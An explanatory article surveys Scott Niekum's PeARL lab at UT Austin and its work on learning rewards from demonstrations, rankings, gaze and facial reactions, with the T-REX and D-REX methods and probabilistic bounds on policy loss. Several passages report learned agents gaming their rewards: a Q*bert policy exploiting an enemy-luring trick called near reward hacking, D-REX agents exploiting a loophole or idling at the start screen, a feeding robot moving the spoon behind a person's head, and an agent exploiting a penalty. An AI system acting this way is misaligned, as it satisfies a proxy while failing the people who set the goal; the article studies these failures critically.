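# Scott Niekum's Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL) at UT Austin, 2015 to 2022

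## The lab and the problem of teaching robots by demonstration

The Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL) was a research group in the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin. Scott Niekum directed it from August 2015 until August 2022. Its members studied learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, in which a person teaches a robot or a program a task by showing it examples instead of writing code. The lab's goal was to get personal robots into homes and workplaces with minimal help from robotics experts, according to UT Computer Science's *The Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL)*.

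One reason to teach robots by demonstration is that programming them takes so much labour. In *Professor Scott Niekum Teaches Robots to Help Humans with Dreaded Tasks*, Niekum told Hodges (2018) that an expert needs weeks or months to program one robot for one task in one place, and that this will never scale to every household. Demonstrations can also convey knowledge that people have but cannot spell out. In *New Faculty Profile*, Niekum told Hodges (2017) that even experts struggle to describe a good tennis swing in code, but a decent player can show it.

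Niekum came to robotics from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error to collect reward. Niekum's curriculum vitae lists a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (2009 to 2013) under Andrew Barto, one of the field's founders, and then two years as a postdoctoral fellow with Christopher Atkeson at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Niekum started at UT Austin in August 2015 and in September 2022 moved back to UMass Amherst, which lists the successor group as the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab.

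On its website PeARL set out three research questions:

1. How can human demonstrations and interactions give a robot's learning a head start? Language, gestures and gaze count here alongside the demonstration itself.
2. How can robots improve their own understanding of the world by acting in it, for instance by choosing which experiments to run?
3. How can robots learn from noisy and varied human input and still come with strong probabilistic guarantees of correctness and safety?

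The project page for *Probabilistically Safe and Correct Imitation Learning*, a UT Austin Good Systems project that Niekum led in 2019 and 2020, states that the most successful methods of learning from demonstration offered no guarantees of that kind. The lab had money to work on them from August 2016, a year after it opened, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began a $470,000 grant titled "High Confidence, Efficient Learning Under Rich Task Specifications". The abstract, which Grantome reposts, proposes learning algorithms with probabilistic guarantees on a policy's expected reward and on whether its behaviour meets a written specification. A CAREER award, the NSF's grant for early-career faculty, followed in June 2018 and provided $524,605 for "Safe and Efficient Robot Learning from Demonstration in the Real World". Safety was only part of the lab's work. The two largest grants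 that Niekum led at Austin, of about $1.6 million and $1.4 million, paid for work on human-AI collaborative search and on socially aware robot teams.

### A vase on a table

Suppose someone wants a household robot to put a vase on a table. Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, T, R, d₀, γ). S is the set of states, which describe the positions of the gripper, the vase and the other objects on the table. A is the set of actions, such as moving the arm slightly to the left or opening the gripper. T gives the probability of each next state after an action, because the same action can have different results if, for example, the vase slips. The reward function R gives each state a score, which is high if the vase is in the right place and low if it is broken. The starting distribution d₀ gives the probability of each initial state, and the discount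 γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Each attempt at the task produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards. Given R, the robot has a well-defined problem, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

In a home, nobody writes down the reward function R, so the robot has to learn from a demonstration, which it can use in two broad ways. Behavioral cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to match the demonstrator's action in each demonstrated state. It needs no theory of what the person wanted, but this is also its weakness. If a lamp now stands where the vase went last time, a robot that copies the arm movement may well hit the lamp. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function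 that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, then works out a policy for it. An inferred goal usually transfers better to new states and rooms, as Cui and Niekum (2018) argue in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*.

A demonstration never uniquely determines the reward function. Suppose the person sets the vase between a book and a lamp. The vase might belong to the right of the book, to the left of the lamp, near the middle of the table, or just well away from the edge. A reward function for any of these makes the demonstrated placement optimal, so on this table the difference is harmless. But if the lamp is moved to the far end, the best placement depends on which reward function is used. Repeating the demonstration on the original table won't help, because every repeat fits all of them equally well. Even a reward of zero in every state fits any demonstration, because it makes every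 policy optimal.

Early IRL methods described each state with numbers called features, such as the distance from vase to lamp. They looked for a policy whose expected feature totals, called feature counts, matched the demonstrator's. Many policies can match the same counts, so these methods need another rule to choose among them.

### Keeping every candidate reward

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, doesn't choose. It gives each candidate reward function a probability. The central formula is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the demonstrations D if R were the true reward:

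$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b\in A} e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, under the reward R. At each demonstrated step, the formula compares the action the person took with all the available actions. The higher the chosen action's value under R relative to the others, the larger the fraction and the more plausible R becomes. Multiplying the fractions across steps treats the steps as independent evidence.

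The confidence parameter α represents how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At α = 0, the model demonstrator acts at random, so the demonstrations carry no information. If two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, the model demonstrator picks the better one about 52% of the time with α = 1, about 73% with α = 10, and more than 99% with α = 50. A high α therefore lets the model infer more from each demonstration, but it also makes the true reward seem much less likely whenever the person makes a mistake.

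Bayes' rule then multiplies the likelihood by a prior, P(R), to give the posterior, the updated distribution over reward functions. There are too many reward functions to list, so the usual method is to sample from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program starts from a random reward, changes it slightly, and compares the posterior probabilities of the new and old rewards. If the new reward is more probable, the program moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the old one's. Over many steps, the distribution of the rewards it visits approximates the posterior.

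The program must solve the whole MDP again before it can accept or reject each proposed change to R, because $Q^*_R$ depends on optimal behaviour under R, and a different R generally has different Q-values. Cui and Niekum ran chains of up to about 12,000 samples for a grid of 64 squares. This is feasible when a solution takes milliseconds, but infeasible for a video game, where each solution requires a full run of reinforcement learning.

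### Cheaper evidence about the same goal

Much of the lab's work looked for ways to learn the hidden reward that take a person less effort than giving another demonstration. In Cui and Niekum's ARC algorithm, the person acts as a critic. The robot proposes a trajectory, and the person divides it into segments and labels each one good or bad. Like a demonstrated step, a step labeled good enters the likelihood as the probability of taking that action under a given reward. ARC also learns from steps labeled bad, which enter as one minus that probability.

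ARC also chooses which trajectories to show for labeling. It samples reward functions from the current posterior, takes trajectories from the optimal policy for each, predicts their labels, and estimates how far those labels would shift the posterior. It then uses the trajectory with the largest expected shift as the next query.

Cui and Niekum tested this on 8×8 grids with randomly generated rewards and on a simulated version of the vase problem, in which a robot places an object relative to two others on a table. They measured policy loss, which is how much less return a policy earns than the best possible one under the same true reward. They mainly compared ARC with an older method that asks for the right action at the individual states where the program is least certain. On the most complicated grids, the older method did better per round, though ARC slowly closed the gap. ARC did better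 on the grids once Cui and Niekum counted effort, because labeling an eight-step trajectory took about two cuts. In the placement task, ARC beat both the older method and random queries after five rounds.

That last comparison counts a cut the same as a demonstrated action, but the expert was a program that knew the true reward, so no person tested whether the two should count equally. Another weakness is the amount of computation, since ARC needs two MCMC runs for every state-action pair in every candidate query. When Niekum, Cui and the doctoral student Daniel Brown compared ARC with a newer method in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), ARC still learned more per query but took far longer to run.

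Providing gaze data takes even less effort, since a teacher looks at things anyway. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) set up a puzzle much like the book-and-lamp one, using a ladle, a red plate and a yellow bowl. Twenty people, half of them new to robot arms, wore eye-tracking glasses while they taught a robot, sometimes by doing the task themselves in view of its camera and sometimes by moving its arm by hand. They were told to put the ladle either to the left of the plate or to the right of the bowl. Both instructions led to the same spot, in the gap between the plate and the bowl, so the final placement alone did not show which one a person had followed.

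On average, people looked longer at the object in their instruction. The researchers then added gaze to Bayesian IRL through the prior, which assigns lower probability to reward functions that put more weight on the bowl when the teacher looked longer at the plate, and the reverse. They tested the learned placements on 100 simulated rearrangements of the plate and bowl. With five ambiguous video demonstrations, policy loss fell from 0.678 to 0.046 for the bowl instruction. It fell only from 0.036 to 0.021 for the plate instruction, where Bayesian IRL had already done well without gaze. The average improvement was 67.4% for video and 53.7% for demonstrations by hand, in which teachers kept glancing at the gripper. This is a small proof of concept on one task that the researchers designed to be ambiguous, but it directly addresses the ambiguity that makes IRL hard.

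In a follow-up, Saran, Short, Ruohan Zhang and Niekum turned to Atari games (*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, 2020). They added a penalty to a neural network's training that grows when the network shows little activity in the parts of the screen where human players look. Activity elsewhere is not penalized, because a player may be using something without looking at it. The trained network needs no gaze data when it plays.

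With 15 minutes of human play, the gaze penalty raised behavioral cloning's scores by 95% on average, with gains in 19 of 20 games. It also raised the scores of T-REX, the lab's method for learning a reward from ranked demonstrations, by 390%, but this figure is less reliable because its standard error was 204 percentage points and T-REX improved in only 15 of the 20 games. Cloning is prone to causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that merely accompanies the right action. To test whether gaze helps by reducing this confusion, the researchers printed the player's previous action on the screen. Plain cloning lost 47.8% of its performance on average, and cloning with the gaze penalty lost 34.0%.

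Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) went further in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They asked whether a program could learn without deliberate teaching, from the facial expressions of people watching it work. Seventeen participants watched a simulated taxi earn 6 points for picking up a passenger, lose 1 for hitting a roadblock and lose 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. The researchers told them only that the study was recording their reactions, and did not ask them to teach.

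A neural network then learned to predict the reward from facial movements and head motion. The team gave it no information about the taxi or the map, so that it might work on other tasks. Even people find these reactions hard to read. When the six researchers watched the recordings and tried to rank the three kinds of event, five did better than chance, but only one by a statistically significant margin. The network also did better than chance on recordings held back from its training.

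In live sessions with ten new participants, the taxi used the viewer's face to update its reward estimates as it drove. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, though that is a weak baseline. In seven sessions, the reward ranking that was most probable at the end would lead to optimal behaviour. The team then applied the network to videos of people watching a robot sort cans for recycling. Averaged over viewers, its ranking of eight robot trajectories correlated with the true ranking at τ = 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing averages 0.

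That is a striking transfer for such a small dataset, but it involved averaging over many viewers who had nothing to do but watch, and a robot in a kitchen won't have that many. Cui and colleagues also warn that a company could use the method to read people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent.

### When the rewards are on record

Alongside the demonstration work, Niekum collaborated with Josiah Hanna, Peter Stone, Philip Thomas and others on a related safety problem called off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy (the evaluation policy) would perform using data gathered by another (the behavior policy). A factory could use it to vet a new robot controller before running it. The standard method, importance sampling, multiplies each recorded return by the probability of the trajectory's actions under the evaluation policy, divided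 by their probability under the behavior policy. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely, so strict lower bounds require a lot of data. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) gave up the strict guarantee. They resampled the recorded trajectories many times, used a learned model of the environment to help estimate the policy's value from each resample, and took an approximate lower bound from the low end of these estimates. They described such bounds as "semi-safe". *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, by Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), showed that, contrary to a common assumption, running the evaluation policy itself is often not the most accurate way to measure it. If most of its value comes from rare trajectories, a behavior policy that produces them more often gives a steadier estimate, with the weights correcting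 for the excess. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), which Niekum wrote with Yash Chandak, Thomas and three others, extended the bounds to the whole distribution of returns, including its mean, variance and worst cases. All of this work assumes that the rewards were recorded. In imitation learning the demonstrator's reward function is unknown, which is why Niekum, in a 2019 workshop talk titled *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, called safe imitation learning the "even more difficult problem" and said that very little work had been done on it.

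## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations: T-REX and D-REX

Before 2019, a robot trained with inverse reinforcement learning could rarely do much better than its demonstrator, because the usual methods search for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal. If someone always carries a vase along a slow, wobbly path, the best-fitting rewards will favor wobbling, and a robot that optimizes such a reward will wobble too. Bayesian IRL with a low α can treat occasional mistakes as noise, but it can't correct for mistakes the demonstrator makes consistently.

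In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which learns a reward that explains the ranking of demonstrations rather than one that justifies the demonstrations themselves. It takes several attempts at a task, ordered from worst to best, and fits a reward function whose returns follow the same order. None of the attempts has to be good. For example, if the better attempts wobble less, a reward that penalizes wobbling explains the order, and a robot that optimizes it may become steadier than anyone who taught it. The ranking also rules out an all-zero reward, which would give every attempt the same return.

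### From a ranking to a policy

In the Atari experiments, T-REX started from 12 ranked recordings of each game. For most games, the program repeatedly picked two recordings and cut a clip of 50 to 100 observations from each, until it had 6,000 pairs. It ranked the clips in each pair by the ranks of their recordings. Some of these rankings were wrong, since a low-ranked recording can contain a stretch of good play, but the 12 whole recordings would have given only 66 pairs to train on. The clip from the higher-ranked recording never started earlier than the other clip, so its opening was never compared with the late stages of a lower-ranked recording.

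A neural network then gives a score to each observation, which is a stack of four screen frames with the game score and remaining lives masked out. Adding up the scores over a clip gives its predicted return, Ĵ. The Bradley-Terry model turns two predicted returns into the probability that clip j is better than clip i, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all pairs in which j has the higher rank:

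$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{e^{\hat J_j}}{e^{\hat J_i} + e^{\hat J_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \prec j} \log P(i \prec j)$$

Suppose the network predicts a return of 2 for the worse clip and 3 for the better one. The probability that the better clip is preferred is then e³/(e² + e³), or about 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the two predictions were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training therefore raises the scores of whatever tends to appear in better clips and lowers those of whatever tends to appear in worse ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the returns, so 102 and 103 would give the same loss as 2 and 3. The formula assumes that people compare clips by their total reward, which former lab members later challenged with a model based on regret.

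Last, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy on the learned reward. Because T-REX learns its reward by ordinary supervised classification, it runs reinforcement learning only once, rather than for every candidate reward as in Bayesian IRL. This is why T-REX can handle video games. It also doesn't need to know which buttons the demonstrator pressed.

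A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others, which trained Atari agents from human preferences, had already used the same loss and comparison of short clips. In that system, people keep comparing new clips of the agent's behaviour while it trains, which takes thousands of labels. T-REX instead collects all its supervision before the agent trains. Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 comparisons, while a 2018 system that combined demonstrations with Christiano's method used 3,400 labels. But with T-REX, nobody corrects the reward when the policy reaches situations that the demonstrations never covered.

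### What T-REX achieved

Brown and colleagues made demonstrations of varying quality by saving copies of a PPO agent at intervals while it learned each game from the true score. They also used the true score to rank the demonstrations, so the main results show how T-REX performs with a perfect ranking. In a separate test, crowd workers ranked the same demonstrations. The table gives average scores from the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's typical performance.

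| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

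With the true ranking, T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than twice as high in four. Two established imitation methods, one based on behavioral cloning and one on adversarial training, did not beat the best demonstration in any game.

T-REX failed completely in Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. The learned reward extrapolated poorly. T-REX also did poorly in similar games when it learned from recordings of novice human players. It beat the best human recording in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but fell short of it in Ms Pacman and scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. *SPLASH!* (2025), which proposes a method for long adversarial tasks, lists Hero and Montezuma's Revenge among the long-horizon games that T-REX handles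 badly.

Pong counts as a success in the table, but a score of −2 means the agent lost by two points on average. The learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, presumably because the agent took longer to lose in the better demonstrations.

The Q*bert score is even weaker evidence of an accurate learned reward than it looks. On new recordings, the predicted returns matched the true returns poorly. The policy repeatedly got Coily, an enemy that chases the player, to jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The game awards points for this, but if it didn't, the same result would clearly be reward hacking.

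T-REX also worked on some simulated robots. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it learned from nine poor demonstrations, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, and produced a policy that covered 46.9. In one test on Ant, a four-legged robot, its policy covered only 7.3, while the best demonstration covered 54.6.

Real rankings contain mistakes, so Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and found that T-REX tolerated having about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The crowd workers had a higher error rate in most games. Six workers judged each pair of videos, and the researchers kept the majority answer. These labels were 63% to 88% accurate in seven games and 59% accurate in Enduro. T-REX learned nothing useful in Enduro, but it still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, including Beam Rider, where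 more than a third of the labels were wrong.

For the simulated robots, the researchers also tried replacing the true ranking with the order in which the learning agent had made its attempts, assuming that later attempts are better. HalfCheetah then covered 51.4, slightly more than with the true ranking. Watching someone practise may therefore be enough in some tasks, as long as they improve.

### D-REX: making the ranking automatically

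Often the demonstrations already exist, with no ranking, or they are too similar to rank. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, got around this by making worse demonstrations on purpose. Their method is Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX):

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioral cloning.
2. Run the cloned policy at several noise levels. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
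3. Rank every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more.
4. Give this ranking to T-REX, then train a new policy on the reward it learns.

For each Atari game, D-REX used 10 demonstrations and five noise levels to produce 100 ranked trajectories. It assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that performance falls as noise rises. It therefore learns to give low reward to whatever becomes more common with noise and high reward to whatever becomes rarer. Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions, because it starts by cloning them.

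The paper also gives a condition under which a learned policy π̂ is certain to beat the demonstrator. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and that the true reward differs from it by an error e(s) in each state:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \lVert \Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi} \rVert_\infty + \frac{2\lVert e \rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

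J is the expected return under the true reward, so the left side measures how far the demonstrations D fall short of the optimal policy π*. The first term on the right is the largest difference in any feature count between the optimal policy and the learned one. The second is a multiple of the largest reward error in any state. The demonstrator's shortfall must be larger than any shortfall the learner's errors could cause. The discount factor makes this hard to satisfy. With γ = 0.99, the reward error is multiplied by 200, so an error of 0.01 could lower the return by 2 units. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, but it explains why a poor demonstrator is easier to beat.

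Rankings reduce the error. A perfect demonstration with the vase fits a reward of 1 for the right spot and 0 for everything else, which gives a slightly misplaced vase and a smashed one the same reward. If those two outcomes are ranked, the reward has to be higher for the misplaced vase, which matters when the right spot is out of reach.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how fast comparisons reduce reward ambiguity. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each preference rules out every set of weights that would reverse it. It keeps only the weights on one side of a plane, so they call it a half-space constraint. A random constraint removes about half of the remaining wrong weights, so k constraints leave about 1/2ᵏ of them. Removing x% takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) constraints, which rounds up to seven for 99%. The researchers concede that sampling random constraints on the true reward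 is infeasible in practice. Real comparisons overlap, and seven pairs of similar trajectories would rule out much less. D-REX instead uses noise as an easy way to get varied trajectories.

In tests on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. The gain was 77% for Hopper and 418% for HalfCheetah, although the adversarial imitation method did even better on Hopper. The average gain in Atari was 39%, excluding Q*bert, where D-REX exploited a known loophole.

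D-REX maps its learned rewards to positive values before training the policy, so an Atari agent receives some reward for every extra step it plays. The agents might therefore have learned only to stay alive. To check this, the researchers trained another agent with a constant reward of 1 per step.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
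| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX did better than the constant reward in six games, so there it had learned more than the value of survival. But the constant reward, which only encourages survival, was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so beating the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that D-REX had learned the demonstrator's goal. T-REX compressed its Atari rewards in the same way.

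Some agents trained with D-REX sat at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky settings.

### Does more noise mean worse performance?

The D-REX paper found that average performance declined almost steadily as noise increased in all nine tasks. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, accept that performance falls as noise rises but object that D-REX ignores the shape of the decline. Across five Atari games and five simulated robots, they found that performance follows an S-shaped curve whose details depend on the task. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the order of the noise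 levels. They show that, for three trajectories, it pushes the middle predicted return to halfway between the other two, whether the middle noise level is 1% or 50%.

Their alternative, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), first estimates the reward and the policy with an adversarial form of IRL. It then adds noise to the policy, fits an S-shaped curve to the estimated returns, and trains a new reward to match the curve. Policies trained this way scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX.

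It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the curve. On Hopper, the reward that D-REX learned from its own cloned policy had a correlation of −0.02 with the true reward. But SSRR did no better from the same cloned data (−0.05), and D-REX reached 0.88 with SSRR's trajectories, so the main problem on that task was the cloned policy. The Ant results support the objection better, since SSRR reached 0.97 and D-REX only 0.20 from the same trajectories.

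In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), the three researchers make the more basic criticism that the damage from a random action can depend on when it happens. A random twitch hardly matters while the robot is carrying the vase across an empty table, but it may be disastrous just as the gripper opens. A noisier trajectory can therefore be the better one. Averaging over many runs helps, though it won't remove every wrong label.

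### Rewards that track the wrong thing

A reward can also rank trajectories almost perfectly and still be wrong about the goal. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with the same Bradley-Terry loss; Brown was one of the authors. They used three simulated tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. With 52,326 error-free comparisons per task, the learned rewards ranked 93% to 98% of unseen pairs correctly. Reinforcement learning on those rewards then gave bad policies:

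| Task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every training trajectory brought the spoon towards the face from the front. The learned reward relied on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, which falls as the spoon approaches and keeps falling after it passes. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. This policy had a return of 277 under the learned reward, compared with 124 for the policy that fed people properly, so the failure came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning.

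This is the same causal confusion that gaze data reduced in behavioral cloning, but here it affects the reward. Its effects get worse as the policy gets better at collecting that reward, because optimization drives the policy into states that the comparisons never covered. In the reaching task, removing inputs irrelevant to the goal, such as joint speeds, helped a lot. Hiding the food from the reward model cut feeding success from 97% to 4%, even though an agent with the true reward could do the task without seeing the food. Errors in the preferences lowered policy performance while test accuracy stayed high, so T-REX's tolerance of 15% wrong pairs on Hopper may not carry over to other tasks.

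Tien and colleagues tried penalizing policies for straying from the training data, but the agent exploited the penalty too and performed even worse. They think collecting new comparisons as the policy changes is more promising, a step that T-REX dropped from Christiano's method. The T-REX paper checked its learned rewards by comparing predicted and true returns on trajectories better than any demonstration, and the two matched well in five of the eight Atari games. That check requires the true score, which a household robot won't have.

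*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a one-step task and a finite dataset for which every reward that minimizes T-REX's loss misses the optimal behaviour by a fixed margin. D-REX uses the same loss and has the same problem. This counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

Researchers still use T-REX where rankings are easier to get than rewards. *TROFI* (2025) applies it to a ranked subset of recorded data, then uses the learned reward to label the rest. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses it to learn rewards for business software agents, citing its robustness to noisy rankings.

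Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Imitating the Imperfect*, which studies demonstrators whose skill varies and is unknown. They object that T-REX needs experts to rank demonstrations and that D-REX's assumption about noise may fail in complex tasks. They also object that both methods train the policy on a fixed reward, which can mislead it in unfamiliar states. The objection about ranking seems overstated, because T-REX used at most 66 comparisons per game. The objection about fixed rewards is stronger, because the feeding robot failed in this way. Pan and colleagues' system keeps updating its scoring model as the policy trains, but they didn't test T-REX or D-REX alongside it, so their experiments don't show how much better it would do.

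## Bounding how badly a learned policy might do: from the 2018 bound to Bayesian REX

A learned reward can rank nearly every trajectory correctly and still produce a robot that moves a spoon behind someone's head. Before using such a robot, its owner would want a bound on how badly it might perform, even though nobody observes the true reward, R*.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, gave the first practical way to compute such a limit. It works for any evaluation policy, whether the robot learned it from the demonstrations or an engineer tuned it by hand. The quantity to bound is the policy loss, or expected value difference (EVD):

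$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi_{\text{eval}}, R^*) = V^*_{R^*} - V^{\pi_{\text{eval}}}_{R^*}$$

The first V is the expected return of the best policy, and the second is that of the evaluation policy. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies this loss by ten without changing which policy is best, so a bound is meaningless unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. Brown and Niekum therefore assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.

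Many rewards fit the demonstrations, and the policy's loss is different under each. A cautious bound assumes the worst one. If the demonstrator is optimal, the loss can't exceed the largest difference between the demonstrator's and the policy's counts for any single feature, because the worst possible reward puts all its weight on that feature. But that reward may be very implausible given the demonstrations, so the bound is usually far too high.

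### From reward samples to a bound

Brown and Niekum instead look at the rewards that the demonstrations make likely:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior using Bayesian IRL.
2. Under each one, compute the evaluation policy's loss.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th smallest loss as the bound, where

$$k = \left\lceil Nq + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{Nq(1-q)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

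Here q is the quantile for the Value at Risk (VaR). The 0.95-VaR is the level that the loss stays at or below with 95% posterior probability. z is the standard normal quantile, which is 1.645 for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

With 1,000 samples and q = 0.95, the obvious estimate is the 950th smallest loss. But the sample may by chance contain too few of the bad rewards, so the method chooses a larger loss. The number of samples below the true quantile has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of √47.5, or about 6.9. The method calculates 950 + 1.645 × 6.9 − 0.5, which is about 960.8, and rounds up to 961. The bound is the 961st smallest loss, and 39 of the sampled losses are larger.

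The two 95% figures mean different things. The quantile q leaves out the 5% of the posterior where the policy does worst. The confidence level 1 − δ covers only the error from using a limited number of samples. Running the sampler longer reduces that error but adds no evidence about what the person wants.

The researchers tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 grids, in which each square had one of eight terrain types of unknown value. They compared it with Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's 2008 bound, which is based on Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

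| Demonstrations | 0.95-VaR bound | Hoeffding-style bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. The VaR bound was also accurate, with the true loss below it in 98% of trials.

The older bound is a weak baseline, though. In these grids, the rewards of two squares differ by at most 1 and γ is 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 10, and a limit of 142.59 or even 47.53 rules out nothing. Unlike the VaR bound, the older bound also holds whatever the true reward is, without depending on a prior. Still, lowering the limit on the loss from 10 to 0.94 after one demonstration is useful. Across a range of evaluation policies, the VaR bounds were also often four times tighter than the worst-case bound from feature counts.

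Brown and Niekum used the bound to compare three policies in a driving simulator after a single 100-step demonstration of safe driving. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road.

| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
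| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The VaR bound ranks the three correctly. The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last because keeping to the right lane makes its lane counts very different from the demonstrator's, while collisions take up few time steps and so have little effect on the feature counts.

The bound can fail when the demonstrator makes mistakes. In another grid test, Brown and Niekum had the demonstrator take a random action 20% of the time and varied Bayesian IRL's confidence parameter, α, which they write as c. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds. At c = 50, the bounds were often lower than the true loss, because the model treated random moves as deliberate and fitted the reward to them. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrators. The failure is hard to notice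 because raising c tightens the bound, which makes it look better. Brown and Niekum left setting c for a particular person to future work.

### Choosing questions and knowing when to stop

If the bound is too high, the robot needs more help. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the bound to decide where to ask for it. The robot computes the VaR of its loss from each possible starting state and asks the person for the right action in the riskiest one. It then updates the posterior and repeats until the highest VaR falls below a threshold ε. Dividing the loss by the optimal return makes ε a percentage, such as 5%.

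The robot can also show a trajectory from the riskiest state and ask for a critique, as in ARC. ARC is more accurate per query but much slower. On 8×8 grids, one round of ARC took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the newer method. In a simulated version of the vase task, the robot asked about the riskiest of 50 random table arrangements. Its placements improved faster than with random questions, and the 0.95-VaR bound stayed above its actual worst placement error.

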